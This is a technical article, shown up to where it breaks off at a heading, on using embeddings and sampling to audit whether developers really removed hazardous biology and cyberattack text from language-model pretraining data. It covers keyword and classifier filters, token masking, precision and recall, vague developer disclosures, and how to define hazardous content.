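# Auditing Pretraining Data with Embeddings to Verify That Hazardous Content Was Removed

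## What it means to say hazardous text was excluded

Some developers of large language models remove text about dangerous biology, and sometimes about cyberattack methods, before they train a model, and then publicly say that they removed it. To check this claim, an auditor, who may work for the developer or for someone else, searches the remaining pretraining data for anything that should have been removed. This is hard for both internal and external auditors because neither has read the text.

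A pretraining corpus is the text a language model first learns from, by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Most of it consists of web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes recent open corpora that run to trillions of tokens, come entirely from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and have no summary of their contents. A list of the websites would not help much, because in one portion of 200 billion tokens, 14.7 million sites had each supplied fewer than about a thousand documents.

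Commercial corpora are larger and more mixed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The text includes pages that crawlers gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026, material from partners, user conversations and text generated by older OpenAI models. Even a far smaller corpus of 400 million documents would take one person about 3,300 years to read, at one document a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

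Developers remove hazardous text from the pretraining data mainly because later fixes, such as training the finished model to refuse dangerous questions or trying to make it "unlearn" the answers, are easy to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of text, can rapidly undo unlearning, while filtering the corpus offers more resistance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best later fixes withstood. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

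The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, more so for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It warns of high costs, damage to data quality, and filtering errors, which an audit tries to find.

### The parts of an exclusion claim

An exclusion claim is a developer's statement that it removed text of a defined kind from a named corpus. These claims tend to be short. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, OpenAI reported in a single sentence that it had filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several such statements by frontier developers and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had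 filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, was blunter in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025): "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

A claim that somebody could check would have five parts:

- the definition of the hazard;
- the corpus, in a particular version;
- the filter, meaning the procedure that removed documents (a keyword list, say, or a trained classifier);
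- the share of the hazardous documents that the filter removed;
- the model that learned from what was left.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold.

A claim that hazardous text was excluded depends on which content the developer counts as hazardous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its safety filtering of pretraining data covers personal data and "not safe for work" material, and leaves detection of individual harms to future filtering. Even if that filter worked perfectly, Beam's training data could include every virology protocol on the web and the claim would still be true. OpenAI describes the text for GPT-6 Astra as "filtered for quality and safety" and names no biological or cyber hazard, so an auditor would not know what to look for.

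Models of biological sequences offer an example of a precise definition. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data omits the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. A virologist could check this entry by entry. Prose is not catalogued in this way. O'Brien and colleagues openly avoided defining which text is hazardous and instead targeted an existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, which tests proxy knowledge, meaning less dangerous knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous kind.

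A claim that hazardous text was excluded may refer to the wrong corpus, or to only part of the right one. Developers often train in stages. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens of "annealing" data, which had more instructive and specialist material, and they released models that combine a strict filter in one stage with a looser one in the other. A developer who filtered only the first stage could describe that stage truthfully even though the second stage contained hazardous text. Synthetic data can also introduce hazardous content, since an older model that can produce such content may include it in text used to train a newer one. An auditor therefore needs to know that the filter ran over every source.

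A claim that data was filtered can also refer to very different filters. Those in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 0.94% and 8.42% of the pretraining documents, depending on whether a classifier reviewed the keyword matches and how confident it had to be to reject a document. A filter that catches all the hazardous text can still be a bad one if it also removes ordinary biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats this trade-off as unavoidable because, as long as labels contain errors, a developer must either keep some dangerous text or lose some useful text.

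None of these removal figures gives the share of hazardous documents removed. A filter could discard 8% of a corpus and still miss half of the hazardous text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues call their filtered dataset harmless only "as determined by the classifier". They read samples of the flagged text and found the flags correct, but this check doesn't show how much hazardous text the classifier missed. A mostly harmless document can also contain a hazardous passage, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports from earlier work on data cleaning. Some measures that sound like exclusion remove only part of the text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that, for gpt-oss, OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by a factor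 of about two, which leaves roughly half of each in place.

Even if the corpus is exactly as the developer describes, the model may still answer hazardous questions. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the hazardous knowledge but did well when the test supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. *Shaping capabilities* also notes that work on early language models sometimes found knowledge with no apparent source in the training data.

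The reverse inference, that a capable model's filter must have leaked, is just as unsafe. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b showed notable strength on textual questions about biology and harm, but it tested the model with adversarial fine-tuning and, in some tests, web browsing, to bring out its full ability. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged Muse Spark likely to be "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* lists training data filtering among the protections. Without an account of what the filter targeted, outsiders can't tell whether it leaked or was designed to remove something else.

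### Distance, clusters and classifiers

An auditor who cannot read the corpus can still arrange it. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. In practice a list has hundreds of numbers or more, and one can treat it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The standard measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

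$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a paper on growing viruses in cell culture has the two-dimensional embedding (3, 4), a lecture on vaccines has (4, 3), and a bread recipe has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The dot product of the paper and the lecture is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The dot product of the paper and the recipe is 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so their cosine is 0. The lecture's high score doesn't show that it is dangerous, because nearness in an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, and a harmless text can share its subject with a dangerous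 one.

A cluster is a group of documents whose embeddings lie close together, found without labels. The usual method, *k*-means, starts with a chosen number *k* of centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Wettig and colleagues applied it to their 200 billion tokens with *k* = 24. They use "domain" to mean a division of a corpus by subject or type of page, not a web address, and the word has that meaning here.

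A classifier, by contrast, must be trained on examples that people or other models have labeled as hazardous or harmless. It then scores each new document, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which a document is flagged.

### An invented corpus

A made-up example illustrates the measures of success. After filtering, 400 million documents remain, which the auditor has grouped into 10,000 clusters averaging 40,000 documents each. Unknown to the auditor, 4,000 of the remaining documents are hazardous.

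Prevalence is the share of a set of documents that is hazardous. It is 1 in 100,000 across this corpus but can vary a great deal within it. If the 4,000 hazardous documents were spread evenly, there would be 0.4 per cluster, and clustering would not help find them. If they were all in ten clusters of average size, the prevalence there would be 1 in 100, and a person could find one in an afternoon of reading. Much of the case for an embedding audit rests on the hope that hazardous text is concentrated in roughly this way.

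Now let a search flag 10,000 documents, of which 3,000 turn out to be hazardous. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are in fact hazardous: 3,000 out of 10,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the search found: 3,000 out of 4,000, or 75%. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

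which comes to about 0.43. The auditor can work out the precision by reading what the search flagged. The recall depends on the figure of 4,000, which is exactly what the auditor lacks.

The recall of the developer's original filter is even harder to determine, because it depends on how many hazardous documents the filter removed. If the filter had removed 36,000 and left these 4,000, its recall would be 90%; if it had removed 396,000, its recall would be 99%. The auditor therefore needs the discarded documents as well as the corpus.

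Low prevalence also means that a classifier can score well on a test set and still flag mostly harmless documents. Chen and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.94 for the classifier they later used, testing it on documents that a language model had written for that purpose. A hypothetical classifier would earn the same F1 on a test set split evenly between hazardous and harmless documents if it caught 94% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. On the invented corpus, it would catch 3,760 of the 4,000 hazardous documents but flag about 24 million harmless ones, so roughly one flagged document in 6,400 would be hazardous.

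The test documents may also differ from real ones. The classifier that did best on Anthropic's synthetic test, with an F1 of 0.96, did badly in use. A two-step filter that included it slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The filter they chose, which used only the classifier with an F1 of 0.94, lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so about two thirds of the above-chance performance remained.

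Finding no hazardous text in a search therefore doesn't establish that the corpus contains none. If an auditor reads 10,000 documents drawn at random from the hypothetical corpus, the expected number of hazardous documents among them is 0.1. The auditor has about a 90% chance of seeing none, even with all 4,000 still in the corpus. Sampling bounds determine how large a sample would have to be and what limit it puts on the number remaining. The main reason to search by a method other than the developer's own filter is that rerunning that filter at the same threshold will find nothing, whatever the corpus contains, because the remaining documents have already passed it.

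In rough outline, the auditor first defines the hazard and collects labelled examples of hazardous and harmless text for reference. They then compute embeddings for the corpus, divide it into domains and check that the division makes sense. They search the domains near the hazardous examples, read what turns up, and sample the rest to estimate what the search missed. They look separately for disguised text and for text that embeddings represent badly. Finally, they compare the findings with the trained model's knowledge of the hazard. No published audit seems to include all these steps for a frontier developer's corpus, so the evidence for the individual steps comes mostly from related work, such as tests of filters and studies of the composition of web corpora.

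## How hazardous text is filtered out before training

Developers filter a pretraining corpus with methods that are faster than reading it, such as counting specialist words or scoring each document with a small model. An auditor needs to know which method the developer used, because each tends to miss a different kind of text.

### Keywords, then a classifier

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* is unusually well documented. They started from 15,231 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. For each paper, they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then to check that each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in proxy papers,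 which ruled out words common throughout biology. This left 6,178 terms. A random sample includes "filoviruses" (the family that Ebola belongs to), but also "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly".

A single such term is weak evidence that a document is hazardous, so the filter sets aside only documents that contain at least two. Of the 409,935,485 documents in the pretraining corpus, 91.58% had fewer than two and stayed in without further checks. O'Brien and colleagues treated the other 8.42%, about 34.5 million documents, differently for different models. The "strong" version of the filter removed them all, while the weaker versions passed them to a classifier, which could return a document to the corpus.

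The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them proxy documents. Since nearly all the original examples were scientific papers, they had a Llama model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that another Llama model had labelled. They also included papers on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep. This makes sense for a biology filter, but a developer who reused it could not claim to have also removed cyberattack methods.

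ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues cut longer documents into pieces, scored each piece, and rejected the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold. This catches a dangerous page in the middle of a long, otherwise harmless report. It also makes long documents more likely to be rejected by mistake. If the classifier wrongly rejected 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent, a harmless document of 20 pieces would have an 18% chance of being rejected.

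The order of the two stages matters for an audit because the classifier only scores documents that contain at least two keywords. Adding the classifier can therefore only reduce the number of documents removed. Hazardous text written in everyday words, or in a language that the keyword list does not cover, stays in the training data without any check of its meaning.

The keyword stage is there to save compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the whole pipeline took at most 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model, excluding the keyword lookups, which run on ordinary processors. About half of those operations went to generating synthetic examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged pretraining documents took about 0.2% of training compute. Without the keyword stage, the classifier would have had nearly twelve times as many documents to score, which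 would have taken about 2.6% of training compute if they were of similar length.

### What the threshold changes

The classifier scores how likely a document is to be proxy text, from 0 to 1. O'Brien and colleagues used two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.0105. The lower one also captures documents that the classifier rates as only slightly more than 1% likely to be proxy text.

| Training stage | Rule for removing a document | Share removed | Documents removed |
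|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Two or more keywords | 8.42% | 34.5 million |
| Pretraining | Two or more keywords and a score above 0.5 | 0.94% | 3.9 million |
| Annealing | Two or more keywords | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Annealing | Two or more keywords and a score above 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Annealing | Two or more keywords and a score above 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

The document counts follow from the percentages and the size of each corpus.

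A developer could truthfully call the result of any row "filtered for hazardous biology", but the two rules differ by almost 31 million documents in the pretraining corpus. Many of these are presumably ordinary biology or news about COVID-19, which nobody needed to remove. Others may be proxy documents that the classifier scored below 0.5. The model's test results may not be enough to determine how many. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the loosest filter, the 0.5 threshold, but left it out of their main experiments, so their findings on resistance to fine-tuning do not cover it.

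To keep the amount of science roughly constant in one version of the annealing data, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the rejected documents with others that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had approved. An auditor who searches such a corpus for dangerous biology should expect to find many harmless documents that closely resemble hazardous ones, along with any hazardous documents that the classifier wrongly approved.

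### Anthropic's choice of classifier

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared several ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a group of hazards usually shortened to CBRN. The methods vary enormously in cost:

- **Name matching** counts how densely a document mentions items on a list of hazardous names. It is the cheapest method, and it can catch only the hazards on the list.
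- **fastText** learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of adjacent words indicate hazardous text. It mostly ignores word order beyond those pairs.
- **A fine-tuned classifier** is a small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text.
- **A prompted classifier** is a large model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to flag anything that violates a written set of rules. Chen and colleagues tried two sets of rules.
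- **Holdout loss** compares how well two language models predict the same document.

The last of these needs some explanation. A model's perplexity on a text measures how badly it predicts the text, token by token, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues made a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, either by fine-tuning it on such documents or by putting them in its prompt. They flagged a document when the canary predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. One way to write the comparison for a document *d* is

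$$\text{score}(d)=\log \text{PPL}_{\text{ordinary}}(d)-\log \text{PPL}_{\text{canary}}(d)$$

where PPL is perplexity. Suppose a bread recipe has a perplexity of 12 under both models. Its score is 0. A weapons document with a perplexity of 20 under the ordinary model and 10 under the canary scores log 2, or about 0.69. The subtraction is needed because low perplexity alone would mostly pick out text that any model finds easy, such as cookie notices.

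The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best on the synthetic test, was too expensive to run over the whole corpus because the compute required grows with the size of the model. By a rule of thumb that O'Brien and colleagues use in their estimates, training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model over existing text takes roughly two. A classifier as large as the new model would therefore add about a third to the compute needed for training, while one a hundredth of the size would add about 0.3%.

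Chen and colleagues therefore ran the small classifier over all the data. They also tried adding name matching and a second step with Sonnet, but settled on the small classifier alone. Name matching brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names, and the Sonnet step did not work in practice.

They report the filter's threshold, 0.939, but not the share of documents it removed. The threshold alone is of little use to an auditor. Two classifiers can distribute their scores very differently, so a threshold of 0.939 isn't necessarily more permissive than the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't connect the filter to any Claude model that Anthropic has released.

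### Hiding tokens instead of removing documents

If a textbook has one dangerous page, a document filter must either discard the whole book or keep the page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested two methods for hiding only the dangerous part of a document and keeping the rest.

The first is loss masking. The loss is the total of a model's errors in predicting each token during pretraining. Loss masking leaves the hazardous tokens out of that total:

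$$L=-\sum_{t} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual token *x* at position *t*, given everything before it. The mask *m* is 0 for a hazardous token and 1 for any other. The model is not trained to produce the hazardous tokens, but they remain in its context when it predicts later ones. Removal, the stricter method, also replaces each hazardous token with a special marker, so the model never processes the original text.

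Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computing. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can roughly describe. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with weaker signals, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier that needs less compute, built on two small models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards.

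Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous biology because their models, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced general biology ability less than document filtering did. This result is less certain to hold for a narrow hazard. Rathi and Radford point out that a sparse autoencoder may lack suitable features for a harder subject, but they also found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse.

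Token filtering makes an auditor's job harder because the stored corpus no longer shows which tokens the model was trained to predict. Loss masking excludes hazardous tokens from the training loss but leaves them in the corpus, so an embedding search may find a hazardous passage even if the filter worked. The auditor also needs the mask and evidence that the training run applied it.

If the developer used markers instead, the passage is gone, but the surrounding text may still give the document an embedding close to hazardous material. The search will then return documents whose dangerous parts have already been removed. A better check would delete the hidden tokens, compute new embeddings for the remaining text, and look for passages that are still hazardous.

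Even with a correctly applied loss mask, a model may still learn from hazardous text. If a document gives a hazardous procedure and then discusses why it works, and the classifier masks only the procedure, the model is still trained to predict the discussion with the procedure in its context. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that masking may let a model form useful internal representations of the masked tokens.

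Token filtering also changes how success is measured. Suppose a 2,000-token article contains a 100-token hazardous passage, and the filter hides 80 of those tokens. A count by document could record a success, but recall by token is 80%, and the 20 tokens that remain may be the ones that matter. A developer who claims to have excluded hazardous text by token filtering should therefore report the share removed and the recall in tokens, and say which of the two methods they used.

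### What developers disclose

Commercial developers publish much less than these researchers do. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the online edition of the model card from August 2025, calls the filters reused from GPT-4o "CBRN pre-training filters". An auditor can tell from this name which hazards the filters target, but not where they draw the line between hazardous and ordinary biology. The name also doesn't cover cyberattack methods. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* describes how OpenAI halved several biology datasets, but that is a separate measure and doesn't show what share of text the filters removed.

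In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues also criticised imprecise statements from Google, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI's wording is vaguer still in *gpt 5*, the system card for GPT-5. Its passage on "rigorous filtering" of data mentions reducing personal information and using safety classifiers against harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, but not biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2026 training summary for GPT-6 Astra and Meta's 2026 account of its protections are no more specific.

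Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for descriptions of harm filtering in 55 technical reports on language models. They studied the filtering of toxic and discriminatory text, not text about weapons, but found the same lack of detail. They list ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text. They also found that developers had become less open over time. The makers of C4, a web corpus from 2020, released both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone can compare them to see what the filter removed.

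Developers have reasons for saying so little about their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues mention competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Publishing everything a good filter removed would also give someone planning an attack a convenient collection of hazardous text. But developers could still publish the share of data removed or the filter's recall. *Deep Ignorance* states a target and reports removal shares and, for the keyword stage, recall on labelled test documents, but it concerns research models and proxy knowledge.

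### Harmless text that filters remove

O'Brien and colleagues printed a few random examples of annealing data that their filter still removed after the classifier had reviewed it at the 0.0105 threshold. They include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering. The first two mention a pandemic, but it is hard to see why the filter removed the third. That question came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and O'Brien and colleagues think most of the documents removed from that site were removed by mistake.

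Such mistakes can affect some subjects or people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this for seven filters aimed at toxic or low-quality text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, identified the people named in them, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. A list of mostly sexual words, of the kind used to clean C4, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women but 2.3% of mentions of Western men. One of the classifiers, profanity-check, removed 0.89% of mentions of Western women and 0.21% of mentions of Western men. A biology filter would wrongly remove different text, probably medical and public health writing, but someone would have to read what the filter discarded to confirm this.

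The same study casts doubt on the phrase "filtered for quality and safety", which OpenAI used to describe the text for GPT-6 Astra. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one quality filter to select text resembling Wikipedia. It removed about 15% of the sentences they tested, yet kept more than 90% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged. A quality filter could do even worse on hazardous biology, because a detailed laboratory protocol may be the kind of careful, technical prose it selects. The toxicity filters also gave different results. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a fastText classifier had flagged, so two developers could both report removing toxic text but have removed largely different sentences.

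There is a good case for accepting some over-removal. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that discarding around a tenth of the training data did so little harm to most of their benchmark scores, and they concluded that removing too little was the more common problem. Losing an article about basketball hardly affects a model, since the web has plenty of others, but a single surviving protocol might give it the hazardous knowledge the filter was meant to keep out.

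The argument is weaker for text close to the hazard. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly made a model worse at chemistry and biology, which a developer with customers in medicine or drug research can't easily give up. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may also change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect. A commercial developer therefore has a reason to loosen the threshold, but this would let in borderline documents, where hazardous text is most likely to be found.

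## Deciding what counts as hazardous and collecting reference documents

Reviewers are most likely to disagree about borderline documents, such as Wikipedia's short article on combination antibiotics, which explains that doctors sometimes give two drugs together because bacteria have become resistant to one of them. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed this article from the annealing data. The paper names antimicrobial resistance among the subjects of removed Wikipedia articles that were probably proxy documents, although removing this one looks like a mistake. An auditor who found the article in another developer's corpus would need a rule for whether to count it as hazardous.

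Without a written definition of hazardous content, the audit's result depends on who reviews the documents. If one reviewer finds 3 hazardous documents in a sample and another finds 30 in the same sample, their estimates for the whole corpus will differ tenfold. The auditor should use the developer's definition if there is one, because the developer's claim to have removed hazardous content refers to it. Otherwise the auditor has to write one, and the findings apply only to that definition.

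Rules for doubtful cases help reviewers agree. When O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model to label web pages, they gave it a list of hazardous categories and instructed it to label a page as hazardous if it matched any one of them. They also instructed it to label borderline pages as hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID-19. They redacted the categories from the published prompt, presumably for safety, so an outside auditor can't apply the same definition.

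### Subject, capability or use

The simplest way to define hazardous content is by subject. Most of the six topics in WMDP-Bio are defined this way, including dual-use virology, bioterrorism and research on viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). Reviewers will usually agree on a document's subject, and embeddings mostly reflect it, so an embedding search can follow such a definition closely. But the definition also covers vaccine research, gene therapy and much of the news about any outbreak.

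A definition by capability classifies text by what it would let someone do that they couldn't do before. This is closer to the actual worry, because a history of a weapons programme and a working laboratory protocol may share a subject, but the protocol adds far more capability. However, judging this takes expertise, and experts may differ on how much a text adds to what is already easy to find.

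Readers' likely use of a page is a poor test of whether it is hazardous, because reviewers can only guess who the readers are, and the guess hardly matters for pretraining data. A hospital manual and a post on an extremist forum might contain the same paragraph, and most people would worry more about the post. But a model that has learned the paragraph from either source can repeat it to users who never saw either page.

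A workable definition can therefore use subject to decide which documents to read and capability to decide which of them to count.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The most fully developed example of a definition by capability comes from a debate about access to biological data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) addressed this debate in *Science*, after more than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on such data. A longer paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from the data. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

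| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: crossing between species, range of hosts, survival in the environment, escape from detection | Accredited users |
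| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: spread, severity, evasion of immunity, resistance to medical countermeasures | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms | Pre-screening |

BDL-1 covers only sequences and structures. The higher levels mostly cover data that connect a virus's sequence to what the virus does, because Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't easily work out the effects from the sequence. Some evidence suggests that excluding data limits what a model can do. Evo 2, which was trained without genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, did poorly at predicting how well human viruses would function. Fine-tuning it on such viruses improved its predictions for others it had not seen. But Bloomfield and colleagues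 also point to models that predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough to predict what a virus does, the ranking will need revision.

The definitions are also not yet precise enough for two reviewers to apply them the same way. Each of the four restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable some kind of learning. Later in the same paper, Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research policy for asking scientists to apply a standard with the same wording, which they consider too vague. They want rules that treat similar cases the same way, and they propose that an expert board turn the levels into lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

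The levels are only a starting point for a web corpus. They mainly classify sequences, structures and experimental measurements, while most web text is prose. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the levels, says that the concern is models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf chatbots. The restricted levels also cover only viruses, so a text about bacteria or toxins would fall into BDL-0 even if it was very dangerous. And they don't separate reporting a result from explaining how to reproduce it, a difference that matters a great deal in prose.

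An auditor can still use the properties listed in BDL-2 to BDL-4 by asking whether each document explains how to change one of them in enough detail for someone to act on it. A laboratory paper might meet this test, but a news story saying that a new variant spreads faster would not, because it mentions a listed property without explaining how to change it. The definition would need separate entries for bacteria, toxins and practical know-how.

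The definition of hazardous content would also need a date. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then saves lives. A developer who follows that principle might rightly keep text that an auditor would mark as hazardous a few years later.

Pannu also told Axios that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", so developers have to guess.

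### Why cyberattack methods are harder to define

Administrators use software vulnerability reports to learn which product has a flaw, how serious it is and what to fix, and attackers need much the same information. A report is most useful to attackers before most people have installed the fix, so how hazardous it is changes over time.

A corpus collected for defenders illustrates the difficulty. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, gathered 219,661 documents to train language models for security research and defensive analysis. About 71% of them are CVE records, which are entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These average only 152 tokens. The rest includes:

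- ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and D3FEND, its counterpart for countermeasures;
- Sigma rules, which describe how to spot an attack in a computer's logs;
- Atomic Red Team tests, which imitate one attack technique at a time so that defenders can check whether they would notice it;
- security reports, official guidance, manuals for software platforms and Wikipedia text.

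Reviewers could correctly classify an Atomic Red Team test in three different ways if they had not agreed whether to define hazardous content by subject, capability or likely use. The test's subject is cybersecurity, like that of everything else in the collection. It demonstrates an attack technique, so a definition based on capability would count it as hazardous, at least on a strict reading. Its likely use, however, is defensive.

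Ovadia and colleagues had a language model score 7,916 security blog posts and kept 2,995. They were looking for "concrete, actionable descriptions of threats, attacker behavior, and real-world incidents" rather than general or purely defensive commentary. A developer who wanted to exclude cyberattack methods would want to discard many of the posts they kept.

Discarding such text would probably make a model less useful to defenders. Ovadia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewritten versions of their documents and then on instructions. It averaged 62.4% on cybersecurity benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for a model trained only on the instructions. They acknowledge that better vulnerability analysis may also make attacks easier.

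A narrower definition, such as "contains working code or complete steps for an attack", would be easier to apply consistently than "would be useful to an attacker" and would exclude most CVE records. It would still include the Atomic Red Team tests. If the developer decided to keep those to help defenders, it should state the exception in its claim, so that an auditor who finds them does not report that the filter failed.

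### The WMDP biology papers

A definition of hazardous content is easier to apply with examples, and an embedding search requires them. The best-known public examples for biology are two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The WMDP Benchmark assembled them for research on unlearning. The "forget" collection has 24,453 papers that contain proxy knowledge, including papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The "retain" collection has 66,360 papers on general biology.

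The retain papers are less useful as harmless examples than you might expect from their number. To keep hazardous material out, WMDP excluded papers that contained keywords from the benchmark's topics. This probably also removed many harmless papers on the same topics, which are the ones an auditor most needs. A search might separate the two collections almost perfectly by telling virology from, say, plant biology, and still be unable to tell a dangerous virology paper from a harmless one.

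O'Brien and colleagues added variety to these scientific papers with rewritten versions and labelled web pages. They had a language model rewrite every proxy paper they used as a lecture, a multiple-choice exam and an article, but did the same for only a sample of the harmless papers. Their paper names the rewriting model as Llama 3.1 8B in one place and Llama 3.3 70B in another. About 11% of the roughly 75,000 web pages counted as proxy text.

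| Documents | Proxy, training | Other, training | Proxy, test | Other, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 15,231 | 59,041 | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten versions | 45,801 | 18,575 | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Labelled web pages | 6,485 | 53,051 | 1,027 | 6,637 |

A further set, about as large as the test set, served for choosing settings such as the keyword cutoff.

Every version of a paper has to stay in the same set as the original. Otherwise, a classifier trained on a paper could recognise the lecture version in the test set by its unusual terms and numbers. An embedding search would have the same advantage, because the lecture would lie close to its own source among the reference documents. The test would then measure only whether the search can find text it already has in another form. If the four versions were assigned at random, each with an independent three-in-four chance of landing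 in the training set, a given test document would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of having at least one other version there.

Rewriting also has limits that aren't visible in the document counts. O'Brien and colleagues told the model to keep all the technical terminology and data in the lectures and articles, so these versions change the format but not the vocabulary. An auditor therefore can't use them to test whether a search would find the same knowledge in everyday words. The web pages can't be used for this test either, because O'Brien and colleagues drew them only from documents that the keyword filter had already flagged.

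The uneven rewriting could also teach a classifier to treat the style of a model-written lecture as a sign of hazardous content, because about 71% of the rewritten documents in the training set are proxy text, compared with about 21% of the originals. The simplest remedy is to rewrite equal shares of the hazardous and harmless documents.

### Building the reference set

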